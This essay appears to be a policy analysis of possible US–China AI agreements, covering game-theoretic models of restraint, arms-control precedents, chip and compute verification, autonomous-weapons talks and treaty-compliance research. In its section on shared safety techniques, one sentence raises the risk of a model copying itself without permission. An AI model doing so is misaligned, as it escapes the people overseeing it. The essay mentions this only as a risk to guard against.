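In the basic game, two states that restrain themselves have 6 to divide each year, and each will keep the agreement if its share is at least 5 − 4d. At d = 0.5 only an equal split can last, while at d = 0.9 any division that gives each state at least 1.4 can last. Suppose A could have 3 a year now, or could keep racing at 1 a year until B gives in and accepts a deal that gives A 4. At d = 0.5 A would lose more than it gained by waiting even one year, but at d = 0.9 it would benefit from holding out for up to three years. B can make the same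 calculation, so both may end up racing while each waits for the other to give in.

The obvious dispute over an AI agreement is whether to freeze each country at its current level, which favours the United States, or to set the same ceiling for both, which lets China catch up. If China is willing to wait and expects a common ceiling within three years, it has good reason to refuse a freeze this year.

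The risk of catastrophe shortens bargaining. When it is included, each year of racing lowers A's payoff by 2 instead of raising it by 1, and holding out is worthwhile for one year at most. Governments can also make the first terms less important by agreeing to revise them later, though terms that are easy to revise may also be easy to abandon.

### The security dilemma

Both objections assume that each government understands what the other is doing. Without that understanding, one state arms because it feels unsafe, and its neighbour feels less safe as a result and arms too. Both end up worse off, although neither wanted to attack. Robert Jervis described this dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) and thought it was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when preparations for the two look alike.

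AI comes close to that worst case in cybersecurity. A model that finds software flaws can help its owner repair them or break into other people's computers, and an outsider who learns that the model exists can't tell which the owner intends. Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that if America's adversaries see its AI development as a severe enough threat, they may become more likely to take extreme preventive action, even if the feared technology turns out to be impossible. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could lower the risk by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries.

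Restraint is difficult for a government trying to stay ahead, but some gestures help defence more than attack. China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay written after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find security flaws, proposes a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a new model crosses an agreed threshold. Software makers would have time to repair their products before anyone used the model freely. Beijing would promise to do the same if a Chinese model ever pulled ahead. That promise is easy to make and hard to test because it requires nothing of China today.

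### Is mutual restraint rational for AI?

Martin and Kelly's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), published two days before the Shenzhen summit, argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Root models a one-off game and reaches the opposite conclusion. Both can be right on their own assumptions. Restraint is a mistake in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but it is rational in a repeated one if the states value future payoffs enough, and in a stag hunt if each state expects the other to show restraint.

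A state can expect its rival to show restraint only if it has some way of checking. Martin and Kelly argue the next day, in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, that states can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. Without this second argument, their first would persuade only governments that already trust each other.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) quantify a similar claim in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They studied AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has done or block certain uses, and wanted to answer critics who say any agreement would tempt its members to defect.

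Aarne and Petrie model a rivalry between two blocs. If both cooperate, the balance of power stays roughly as it is and they avoid the major risks. If they race, one eventually wins a secure dominant position, unless a catastrophe harms both first. A bloc that breaks an agreement improves its chance of winning but restarts the race, which brings back the risk of catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie assume that each bloc values winning one and a half times as much as the existing balance, and that the first to defect has a 75 percent chance of winning. On those assumptions, even a perceived 10 percent chance of catastrophe could be enough to make both blocs join an agreement and stay in it.

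A rough calculation gets close to their figure. If the existing balance is worth 1, winning 1.5, and both losing and catastrophe 0, a defector with a 75 percent chance of winning can expect about 1.13 without a catastrophe. An 11 percent chance of catastrophe cancels the advantage over 1. That threshold rises to 26 percent if the defector's chance of winning is 90 percent, or to 56 percent if winning is instead worth three times the existing balance. The model is a useful reply to the claim that defection is inevitable, because it shows that agreements can be stable, but it can't show that the American and Chinese governments value winning as modestly as Aarne and Petrie suppose.

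Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that relies on verification would probably be more stable than one in which the chips themselves enforce the rules, because cheating would give the defector a smaller advantage. If one side catches the other cheating under a verification agreement, it can start racing again immediately. If the chips enforce the rules, its own chips are still locked, while the cheater may have spent months learning how to unlock them. The exception would be a technology so powerful that a few hours of cheating could decide the contest, which they did not find plausible in 2025.

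### Do rivals agree only at parity?

McGuire, who also worked on arms control with Russia during Trump's first term, thinks history makes an early AI agreement unlikely. In *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, he argues that rivals have signed strategic arms agreements only at overall parity, or after one of them decided that it could not win. START in 1991 and New START in 2010 set the same limits for both sides on the vehicles that deliver strategic nuclear weapons. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze missile numbers when the Soviet Union had more, but it did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, where the United States was ahead. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had concluded that his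 country could not afford the arms race.

The first Trump administration wanted China to join a treaty limiting active nuclear warheads. In 2020 the United States had about 3,800 of them and China had perhaps fewer than 300. The Carnegie Endowment judged that an agreement on nuclear weapons alone was effectively impossible, because Beijing could accept parity but Washington could not.

Parity might help because an agreement fails if either side leaves, so it is only as strong as the commitment of the side that gets less. In the game, the follower needs a d of 0.75 when the payoffs are 4 and 2, but only 0.5 when the shares are equal.

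The claim is weak as a general rule of history, though. Its exception for a side that has given up could explain away almost any unequal treaty, since signing one can itself look like giving up. There are also few cases, nearly all between the same two countries. The 1972 agreements came when relations were generally improving, so parity may not be the only reason for them.

The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests is the most awkward case. McGuire counts it as a deal between equals because both sides accepted the same limits after many tests. But the United States then had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and countries of unequal strength can accept equal terms. McGuire's earlier essay offers a better explanation. Talks had produced nothing substantial until the Cuban missile crisis, and the test ban and a hotline followed within nine months. Both governments had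 become more frightened of a war. In the model, that change can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without any change in who is ahead.

The claim is also about limits on strategic weapons, but much of what the United States and China are discussing does not involve such limits. The two countries can warn each other about accidents without being at parity. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticizes McGuire for treating a dialogue on reducing risks as an arms control negotiation.

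Even people who accept the historical pattern draw opposite conclusions from it. The China Books Review essay predicts no credible conversation about control until China has comparable capabilities. McGuire wants to close the loopholes in export controls to convince China that it can't catch up. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) agree that China will reject a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, but they want Washington to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides. Another Lawfare essay argues that a race would be wrong for both countries even if neither were ahead.

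A larger lead would probably make China more willing to settle, as McGuire expects, because it would have less hope of winning. But it would also change American incentives. If China's payoff from racing alone fell to 3.5, it would need a d of only 0.2, while a United States that expected 20 from racing alone would need 0.89. The United States would then replace China as the harder party to keep in the agreement. The China Books Review essay adds that the further behind China believes it is, the more reason it has for sabotage.

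Mahmood reported in November 2026, without naming anyone, that "US policymakers" wanted to extend the lead by up to two years before negotiating. The figure most likely comes from McGuire, who wrote in an essay before the May summit that tighter export controls could stretch the lead from eight months to "eighteen or twenty-four". Mahmood's passage on parity also follows McGuire's September essay almost word for word. McGuire had left the government by then, so the two-year lead is probably a former official's proposal rather than American policy. Bessent did tell CNBC in May, as Lawder reported, that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance", but the administration has been talking to China without waiting for a longer one.

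### What transactional politics changes

A government has a low d if it wants every exchange to pay off soon or doubts that the deal will outlast the leaders who made it. If a government values a benefit next year at 90 percent of the same benefit today, but sees only a 60 percent chance that the agreement will survive until then, its d is 0.54. That is just enough for the basic game, but far too little if cheating would stay hidden for four years.

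If both governments accept that racing is dangerous, impatience matters much less. Restraint is then better than cheating even in the first year, provided each government expects the other to show restraint too. Transactional politics weakens that expectation by making promises less credible. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, cites China's poor compliance with a 2015 cybersecurity agreement as a reason for vigilance, though it still favours talks. Beijing can point to the Iran nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018 while Iran was mostly complying. Either government could reasonably put the chance that the other will keep its word below one half, which would make racing the better choice even for a government that fears the race.

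One advantage of transactional governments is that they are used to giving something in return for what they want. If a freeze gives the leader 4 and the follower 2, the leader can transfer 1 to the follower in some other form, and both then need a d of only 0.5. The form matters because advanced chips would also raise the follower's payoff from racing, whereas lower tariffs would not. So far neither country has visibly made concessions in exchange for the other's promises on AI.

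Payment in instalments works better than a lump sum because the payer can stop paying after a violation. It also suits an impatient government. The government with a d of 0.54 over a year has a d of about 0.86 over a quarter. If its rival could discover a violation and cut off the next payment within three months, the quarterly figure would apply, which is well above the 0.5 the government needs.

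## Which AI subjects could rivals agree on, and could they check compliance?

A government can withhold what it promised a rival that breaks an agreement only if it finds out about the violation. Inspectors can detect violations, but they also see things they did not come to check. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this side effect is the main reason rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons. Their argument helps sort the AI subjects that the United States and China might discuss by how much inspection each needs. Some need little or none, while others would need inspectors in the places that both governments guard most closely.

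### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Two rivals could both save money by agreeing not to have an arms race. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for the lack of such agreements, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, since a government that wants to prove its innocence can let the other side inspect wherever it likes. Governments refuse because inspectors would also learn other things. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

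In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B promises not to arm, and state A watches for cheating. In any short period, B could start a secret programme that costs c and succeeds with probability p. A would notice the attempt with probability m. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under A's punishment. S is what the two sides together gain from having a deal, and A can offer B up to all of it as a reward. If the periods are short enough to ignore the difference between a payoff now and one in the next period, B keeps its promise when

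p + m(1 − p) ≥ (pG − c)/S.

The left side is the chance that A discovers cheating, either from the finished weapons or from monitoring. The right side is the expected gain from cheating relative to the deal's value. With p = 0.1, G = 20, c = 0.4 and S = 4, A needs at least a one-in-three chance of noticing in each period. If G were only 8, A would not need to monitor B at all.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. A second condition, the security requirement, limits how open B can be before A would do better to use what it has learned and attack or start arming. If that limit is at m = 0.5, any level of monitoring between one-third and one-half supports a deal. If it is at 0.25, no level does, and the two sides may end up in an arms race or a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

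If inspections revealed only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible in this model, however much B stood to gain by cheating, because A could watch closely enough to respond at once. But Coe and Vaynman assume that B cannot achieve much in a single period, which fits warships better than AI. If a new AI system could change the balance of power within days, A might have too little time to respond even to a violation it noticed immediately.

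Their evidence comes from three very different settings. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. In captured recordings, Saddam Hussein and his officials discuss whether the inspections threatened the regime. They had reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled Saddam's personal security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

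Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. They failed to limit air forces. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance. Britain did not want inspectors to discover the "bareness of the cupboard", as the minister in charge of the navy described its depleted military stocks.

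During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites made it possible to count missiles from above. Satellites were not enough to verify the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces, because the missiles it covered were small and mobile. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms, so negotiators settled for narrower access. American engineers also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

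According to Coe and Vaynman, these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem therefore seems common, but inspections may not have been the only obstacle in each case. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that the ability to check compliance matters only if both sides are open to a deal in principle. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further and argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the stability that the United States wants to preserve.

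In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states can reach a deal even if they agree only that arming is wasteful. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones. But Trachtenberg's objection has some force for AI, because racing is not simply a waste. Unlike a missile, a frontier model can earn its developer a great deal of money. If cheating in the example brought in 0.4 instead of costing 0.4, A's chance of noticing it would have to rise from 33 to 56 percent.

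AI is also hard to sort into civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma governments face in trying to restrain a military technology without giving up its valuable civilian uses. A large data centre is easy to find, but what happens inside it is hard to judge from outside. It also holds commercial secrets, and sometimes military ones.

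### Five subjects compared

The table applies these two requirements to five subjects. An agreement looks most feasible where rivals share a strong interest and would gain little by cheating, even if nobody can check compliance.

| Subject | Shared interest | Ease of checking | Secrets that checking exposes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying each other of AI incidents | Strong, since both fear accidents and false alarms | Mixed: victims notice some incidents, but others stay inside a company | Some, because a full report can reveal a weakness | The United States and China have promised a channel, without public thresholds |
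| Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state groups | Strong | Fairly easy for models on public release, hard for security inside companies | Few for public models, many for tests involving weapons | Talks in May 2026, no published protocol |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Strong | Close to impossible | The most sensitive of all | Statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2024, not binding |
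| Autonomous weapons | Divided | Hard, because the difference can be a matter of software | Many, including how weapons find targets | UN experts have two years to draft an instrument |
| Limits on training frontier models | Weak so far | Chips are countable, but their use is harder to check | Many, unless new technology hides them | No negotiations, and neither country has accepted a limit |

Government documents give some evidence on the first column. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) draws on forty-four American and Chinese documents collected in April 2024, including laws, policies, company papers and reports on new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line, marked each passage that described a risk or a way of governing AI, and then graded the overlap between the two countries as strong,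 moderate or weak.

The overlap was at least moderate for every major category of risk except privacy. It was strong on the need to tell users enough about an AI system and its outputs. The American standards agency treats such transparency as a foundation for accountability, and a Chinese safety standard requires developers to disclose certain information about their models. Siddiqui and colleagues excluded international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. The agreement they found is therefore more convincing than similar phrases in a summit text.

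The study is dated, though, because Trump has since revoked one of its richest American sources, President Biden's executive order on AI. About twice as many documents came from China as from the United States, and the researchers settled disagreements by discussion instead of measuring how often independent coders agreed. Two governments can also share a worry without wanting a joint rule. Both might have domestic rules requiring chatbots to be transparent and see no reason to sign an international agreement.

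### Promises that need little checking

In 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which shows that rivals sometimes agree even when they have no realistic way to check compliance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) says the two leaders also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. That is broader than the White House's published account of the meeting, which mentions only the decision to use the weapons. Under the narrower wording, either country could use AI to watch for incoming missiles or to draw up options for a president.

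To verify even the narrow promise, the United States and China would each have to let the other's inspectors examine the systems its leaders would use to order a nuclear strike, and neither government would allow that. The statement can work without inspections because few leaders want to hand that decision to a machine, so G in the model is small. The temptation to do so could grow if one government came to fear a first strike that would kill its leaders before they could respond, since automatic retaliation would then look more attractive.

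Governments can even help each other without any promise in return. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to want such locks, so the United States did not need to check whether it installed them. The designs were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A technique that stops a model from copying itself without permission might be suitable for sharing in the same way.

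The United States and China have a similar reason to cooperate against non-state groups, since both governments fear that such groups will misuse AI. The two countries have already agreed to combat cryptocurrency money laundering. Some checks would be easy. American experts could test the safeguards of many Chinese models without visiting China, because the developers publish them for anyone to download, and Chinese experts could test American models as ordinary customers.

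Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company protects its unpublished models against theft. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could develop common security standards and ways for a third party to confirm that a company meets them without seeing the model's weights. Each company would keep its actual defences secret. Checking whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is more delicate, because the best test questions would contain dangerous knowledge.

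Incident notification still needs an agreed definition and thresholds, which the US–China channel lacks. Existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, and Bucknall and colleagues argue that data on incidents that never become public may be just as important. No inspection could guarantee that a government reports every incident, but a country whose networks suffered an attack by a foreign AI agent would know and could ask why it received no warning. A working channel could make such questions routine.

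### Autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls them "already a reality". Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a new rule.

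A binding treaty on autonomous weapons has wide support. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour and only about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. During the convention's review conference in November, the same group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The two counts are not directly comparable, because the first is worldwide and the convention has only 128 parties.

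The same majority has appeared in non-binding votes at the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks. The United States voted in favour then, but opposed a similar resolution in 2025, after Trump returned to office.

At the review conference in Geneva, the majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows how the text weakened over the last two days. Løvold favours a treaty and writes as a critic, but the sequence of drafts is informative:

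- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", which few of them could explain, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.
- At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
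- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

A group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a "significant step forward". It commits governments to work on a text, but the United States and Russia can each still stop the text from becoming law.

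Jurist reports that at the conference the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia considered the existing laws of war sufficient. Perry World House's point applies here, since both governments rejected a binding rule before anyone had to work out how to check compliance. China has been less hostile to a treaty in the past, but it has favoured banning only a narrow class of weapons, such as those that nobody can stop after launch. Most of the autonomous weapons that armies want would remain legal under such a ban.

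Compliance would be hard to check later, because a drone that needs an operator's approval to fire may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other. An inspector would have to examine the software, which would also reveal how the drone recognises its targets and what might confuse it. A rule about use would be easier to check than a rule about design. After an attack, investigators could look for evidence that a weapon had chosen people as targets without an operator, although the army concerned would still control most of the records.

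The summits on responsible military AI have produced only political commitments, and even those have lost support. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the 2024 Seoul summit's document, and neither country signed the declaration in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The understanding on military AI that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit would be a notable change if China confirmed it.

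### Technical work that rivals could share

Scientists in rival countries often work together even when their governments do not. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and China has been the largest foreign partner for American work on AI safety since 2017. Bucknall and colleagues examined four possible harms to judge which kinds of safety research would be least dangerous to share. Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage.

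They applied these tests to four areas and judged two of them to be less challenging:

| Area | What rivals might do together | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Develop ways to confirm claims about a model or a data centre | Inspectors may see sensitive hardware, and each side must trust tools that the other helped to build |
| Protocols | Agree on best practices, such as a definition of an incident | Countries may use the process to promote their own standards |
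| Infrastructure | Build shared software or a computing centre for safety research | The same resources can make models more capable |
| Evaluations | Develop tests of what models can do | Methods that draw out a model's best performance can also help to improve it |

Bucknall and colleagues favor verification and protocols because these areas mostly concern things that both sides already know. A method for proving how much computing power a company used does not make its next model smarter. They do not reject the other two areas. Evaluating whether a model gives false or biased answers, for example, carries much less risk than testing its ability to attack computers.

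The study rests on the judgement of its twenty-two authors, who compare the risks of cooperation but do not estimate its benefits. Their preference for verification is still useful, because governments can begin that work before they agree on any limit. American and Soviet scientists did this during the Cold War in the Joint Verification Experiment, when they jointly tested methods of measuring nuclear explosions and helped to move arms control agreements forward. The Open Skies Treaty used another approach that would suit AI. Its members could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others would see.

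### Counting chips and checking what they do

Limits on training frontier models would need the most demanding checks of the five subjects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China might verify such limits if each expected the other, a well-resourced government, to try to cheat. It considers how to verify where a country's AI chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether the model evaluators test is the one the developer actually uses.

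Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could follow them from the factory to the data centre. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, although they would do both. Power use is a rougher guide. A site with 100,000 advanced chips draws well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide, but training a new model and answering customers' questions can both use that much. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power measurements alone could reliably distinguish the two.

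| What inspectors want to know | Possible method | What they would need to see | How ready it was in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Visits, chip counts and security cameras | The inside of data centres and records of chip sales | Usable immediately, with permission |
| Where the chips are | Chips that prove their rough location by responding to distant servers | Little beyond that location | Chips needed better protection against tampering |
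| What the chips are doing | Repeating a sample of declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust | The code and data for those jobs, inside the trusted site | No such data centre existed |
| Whether chips can join a large training run | Limits on how much data flows in and out of a small group of chips | The physical connections, but no code | Probably needed only minor changes to existing technology |
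| What the chips are doing | A secure processor beside each chip that compares its work with the declaration | Only whether the two match | One version could take less than two years to design and test |
| Whether a test used the right model | A sealed area of the chip that runs only code both sides have approved | The results and proof of the model's identity | Simple versions were close, but perhaps not secure enough against governments |

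Most of the methods that were ready in 2024 are intrusive, such as visits and cameras. Methods that reveal less need years of research. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible even at short notice, because more access can often make up for missing technology. Coe and Vaynman's argument makes this less reassuring, because governments that need an agreement before the new technology is ready will have to accept inspectors in their most valuable data centres, a requirement that has ruined many past deals.

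Limiting the flow of data between groups of chips is an attractive compromise. Chips must exchange enormous amounts of data during training, while a chatbot's answers are only text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to the outside. The group could serve customers efficiently but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors would have to examine the cables but would not need access to the model.

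For other data centres, inspectors could account for how computing time is used. Suppose an agreement caps training at 10^26 operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run that reached the cap would take about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 50,000 of these chips has 108 million chip-hours available in ninety days. To rule out a violation there during that period, inspectors would have to confirm that at least 39 million chip-hours, or 36 percent, went to permitted work. They would not need to know how the rest were used, because too few would remain to reach the cap. In practice, they would have to add up the unexplained time at all of a country's data centres, which makes the task much larger.

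Aarne and Petrie modelled the secure processors in the table when they asked whether an agreement could be stable. Each side would have to trust processors that the other might have helped to make. To build that trust, Aarne and Petrie suggest that experts from both countries could review an existing design or develop a new one together and justify every choice. If they could not work together, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would operate only when both gave the same result. The second processor might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price.

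They would also have inspectors watch the factories and take apart finished devices at random. If inspectors examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one faulty device if 1,000 were faulty, and a 95 percent chance if 3,000 were. Inspectors would learn about the hardware this way, but not about the work customers do on it.

Coe and Vaynman suggest having a third party monitor each country and report only whether it was complying. Both sides would have to trust the third party to keep secrets and to report violations. Iraq's experience with infiltrated inspection teams shows why a country might doubt that its secrets would be safe. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to be effective for many kinds of agreement, and neither needs new technology. They would probably work better in the United States than in China,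 where employees have less freedom to report wrongdoing to foreigners.

### When algorithms improve

All these methods measure computing power, but governments mainly care about what a model can do. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification, because better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computing power. The problem has grown since they wrote. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold above which Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers to report a model. A cap at that level would not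 have restricted most of the Claude models released that year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 69 million chip-hours today would need about 12 million in a year and 2 million in two years. A cap meant to hold capabilities steady would have to fall just as fast. In the data centre with 50,000 chips, inspectors would then have to account for 89 percent of computing time after one year and 98 percent after two, up from 36 percent today. They would also have to watch smaller data centres that they could ignore under the original cap.

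This weakens rules based on compute without making them useless. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which new methods work. A limit on a country's total stock of chips might therefore slow algorithmic progress too. A limit on the size of a single training run would leave companies free to use the same chips for experiments. But a limit on the total would also restrict ordinary commercial use, so the United States and China would give up much more by agreeing to it.

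The alternative is a rule based on a model's capabilities, which would require tests before a developer could continue developing the model or release it. The rule would not go out of date whenever someone found a more efficient method. But both governments would have to trust the tests, and Scher and Thiergart think the science of evaluation is still too young to establish many of the properties that matter. The most important tests would concern cyberattacks and weapons, where rivals have the strongest reasons to hide their methods from each other.

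## What does the record of past treaties suggest?

A government can pass every inspection and still do only what it would have done without a treaty. To find out whether treaties change what governments do, researchers compare governments that join with those that do not, and compare each government's behavior before and after it signs.

### Which treaties have had measurable effects?

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the broadest comparison of past treaties in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They looked for every quantitative evaluation of a treaty among more than two countries and found 224. One of the researchers told the magazine Nautilus that only about 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to pool their results.

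In their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only treaties on trade and finance made measurable progress towards their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. GATT, the post-war trade agreement, was even associated with lower rates of child labour, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with higher ones. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, since they face few consequences for breaking them.

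Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty body, was the only design feature that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to do better, perhaps because negotiators weaken a text to get more countries to accept it. The effects were larger around the time of signing than after ratification or entry into force. That is mildly encouraging for political commitments, which governments can sign without ratifying.

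The finding does not mean that most treaties are useless, because some have had little rigorous study and a rare disaster that a treaty prevented is hard to measure. The synthesis also excluded agreements between only two countries, so it provides no evidence about the American–Soviet arms deals, which are the closest precedents for a bargain between Washington and Beijing. It is much stronger evidence against a large AI convention without penalties than against such a bargain.

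Countries can enforce a trade agreement by taking back a tariff cut from a partner that cheats. A supplier could similarly withhold chip licences from a buyer that broke an AI rule attached to them.

### Do governments comply because they promised little?

In the early 1990s some scholars were much more optimistic. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, leading members of what their critics called the managerial school, found that states generally keep their agreements with little threat of punishment. The school argued that when states fall short, the usual causes are vague texts, a lack of money or skill, and changes that governments cannot control. It therefore recommended help, discussion and more transparency.

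In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the evidence but not the conclusion. They imagined a school board member who finds that orchestras that rehearse less play no more wrong notes at concerts, and decides that rehearsals are pointless. But those orchestras may have chosen easier music, just as governments can choose treaties they will have no trouble keeping.

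Downs and colleagues focus on a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. To show how depth affects the enforcement a treaty needs, they model two countries that each charge a 100 percent tariff. If the countries agree to cut tariffs by 5 percent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to prevent cheating. Deeper cuts require the threat of longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't prevent cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent.

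Downs and colleagues found many shallow agreements in their survey of arms control. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, reduced the number of launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent, roughly as both countries had planned. Downs and colleagues even doubted the depth of the ozone treaty, since polluters had made most of their cuts before it was ratified.

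The 1987 missile treaty and the 1991 START agreement required real cuts with little formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was changing so fast that its earlier plans were a poor guide to what it would have done without a treaty. They write that nobody would judge NATO by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards. Their doubt is reasonable, but it also shows how hard it is to measure an agreement's depth. Their argument establishes that high compliance is weak evidence of success, but not that every deep agreement needs a formal penalty.

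The history of trade agreements better supports the view that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. Under GATT, a country accused of breaking the rules could block retaliation, and members used sanctions only once. When they agreed on deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where approval of retaliation is automatic unless every member objects. But enforcement also needs the support of strong states. In 2019 the WTO's appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

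By this standard, the American and Chinese commitments on AI are shallow. If both governments keep a person involved in launching major military operations for the next ten years, they will have complied perfectly with the understanding that Scott Bessent described, but they would probably have kept a person involved without it.

### How much of the difference comes from who joins?

The same problem distorts comparisons between members and non-members. Suppose a hundred states consider a rule on reporting AI incidents. Sixty have open governments that already report 90 percent of their incidents, and forty have secretive governments that report 20 percent. Fifty of the open governments join, along with ten of the secretive ones. Even if joining changes nothing, members will report 78 percent of their incidents on average and non-members 38 percent.

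Now suppose the rule does have an effect, and the ten secretive members raise their reporting from 20 to 50 percent. The members' average rises to 83 percent, 46 points above the non-members' average, but the rule is responsible for only 5 of those points. Attributing the whole gap to the rule would greatly overstate its effect. Even so, the 5 points are not trivial, because they mean the most secretive members more than doubled their reporting.

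Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, using data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that accept this article promise not to restrict routine international payments, such as those for imports. Signatories had restrictions in 26 percent of their yearly observations, compared with 76 percent for non-signatories. But the share of future signatories with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 percent in the years shortly before they signed. The Fund usually encouraged countries to accept the article only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

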